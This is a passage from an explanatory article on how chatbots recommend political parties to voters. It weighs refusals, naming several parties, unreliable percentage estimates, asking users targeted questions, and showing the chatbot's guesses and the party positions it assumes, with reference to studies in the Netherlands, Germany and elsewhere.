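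ChatGPT's behavior before the midterms suggests that a company can make refusals hold up much better than this. But refusing also withholds help from people who could use it, and in Germany the people with the least interest in politics stood to gain the most. Simon proposes that chatbots send users to official election sites or established voting advice applications. That would help in the Netherlands or Germany, but less so where no good application covers the election.

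A chatbot could also name several parties instead of recommending one. For the Japanese voter who opposes amending the constitution, an honest answer would include all three parties that share this position. In the earlier example, the chatbot would explain that the choice between the center-right and far-right parties depends on how strictly the user wants to limit immigration. Both answers are more informative than a single recommendation and make clear how little the chatbot knows about the user.

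Numbers are riskier because they can look more exact than they are. When Liberties' researchers used the same prompt to ask ChatGPT for percentages, it once put a voter's agreement with one party at 25–35% and another time at 60–70%. To produce a meaningful range, a chatbot would have to apply a fixed formula to many plausible sets of views and count how often each party comes first. Even then, the range would be too narrow if those views all followed the party line.

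### Asking, or showing the guess

A chatbot can ask users for their views instead of guessing them, but each question takes effort to answer. The two Dutch voting advice applications ask about 30 questions. A chatbot could ask fewer if it chose the ones most likely to change its recommendation.

For the conservative user in the first table, the chatbot might keep its guesses about climate and taxes but give a 70% chance that the user's position on immigration is 10 and a 30% chance that it is 8. The far-right party is then at an average distance of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 18 = 11, and the center-right party at 13. If the chatbot asks about immigration first, it can recommend whichever party is closer, and the average distance falls by 3.6 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Asking about taxes would not improve the match, because the two parties have the same position on taxes.

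If the model stereotypes conservatives and gives a 99% chance to a position of 10, it would calculate that the same question would improve the match by only 0.12, so it would probably not ask. Exaggeration therefore makes the guess wrong and also makes the chatbot too confident to check it. A chatbot that chooses its own questions would need either realistic probabilities or a rule to always ask about the issues on which the leading parties differ.

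Some evidence suggests that a little information about a person can improve a model's predictions considerably. Park and colleagues' simulations kept most of the benefit of a full interview when given only a random fifth of it, and well-chosen questions might do better. But that study tested predictions of survey answers, not party recommendations. Pew's simulations also produced large errors despite using detailed political profiles, so a chatbot can't assume that its guesses on the remaining issues are reliable.

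The effort depends on how hard the questions are to understand as well as how many there are. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand ten of the 38 questions in an application end up clicking answers at random. A chatbot can explain the terms before the user answers. Participants in Zhu's research who had not been to university were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, though feeling informed doesn't guarantee a better match.

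Checking the chatbot's guesses takes less effort than filling in a full questionnaire. The chatbot could write, "I've assumed that you want much less immigration and would put economic growth ahead of climate policy. Is that right?" Our conservative could correct both mistakes in one reply. But people may let a plausible guess stand, especially on issues they haven't thought about. If Converse was right that few people hold firm views on most issues, the guess might even give the user an opinion they didn't have before.

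Users also need to see which positions the chatbot attributes to each party. They can correct a wrong guess about themselves, but a Hungarian voter who got an answer from the chatbot that never mentioned Tisza had no way to notice the omission. Wahl.Chat, a chatbot built for Germany's 2025 election, addresses this by taking positions from the parties' manifestos and telling the user when a manifesto doesn't cover a question.

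When a user has offered only a label or a single opinion, the best approach is probably for the chatbot to ask about the one or two issues that separate the likeliest parties, show its guesses on the other issues, and name every party that fits about equally well. This takes a few minutes at most, and it protects conflicted conservatives and other people with mixed views, for whom the label is most misleading. None of these studies compared such a chatbot with a full voting advice application on the same voters, so it is unclear how much less accurate the shorter conversation would be.
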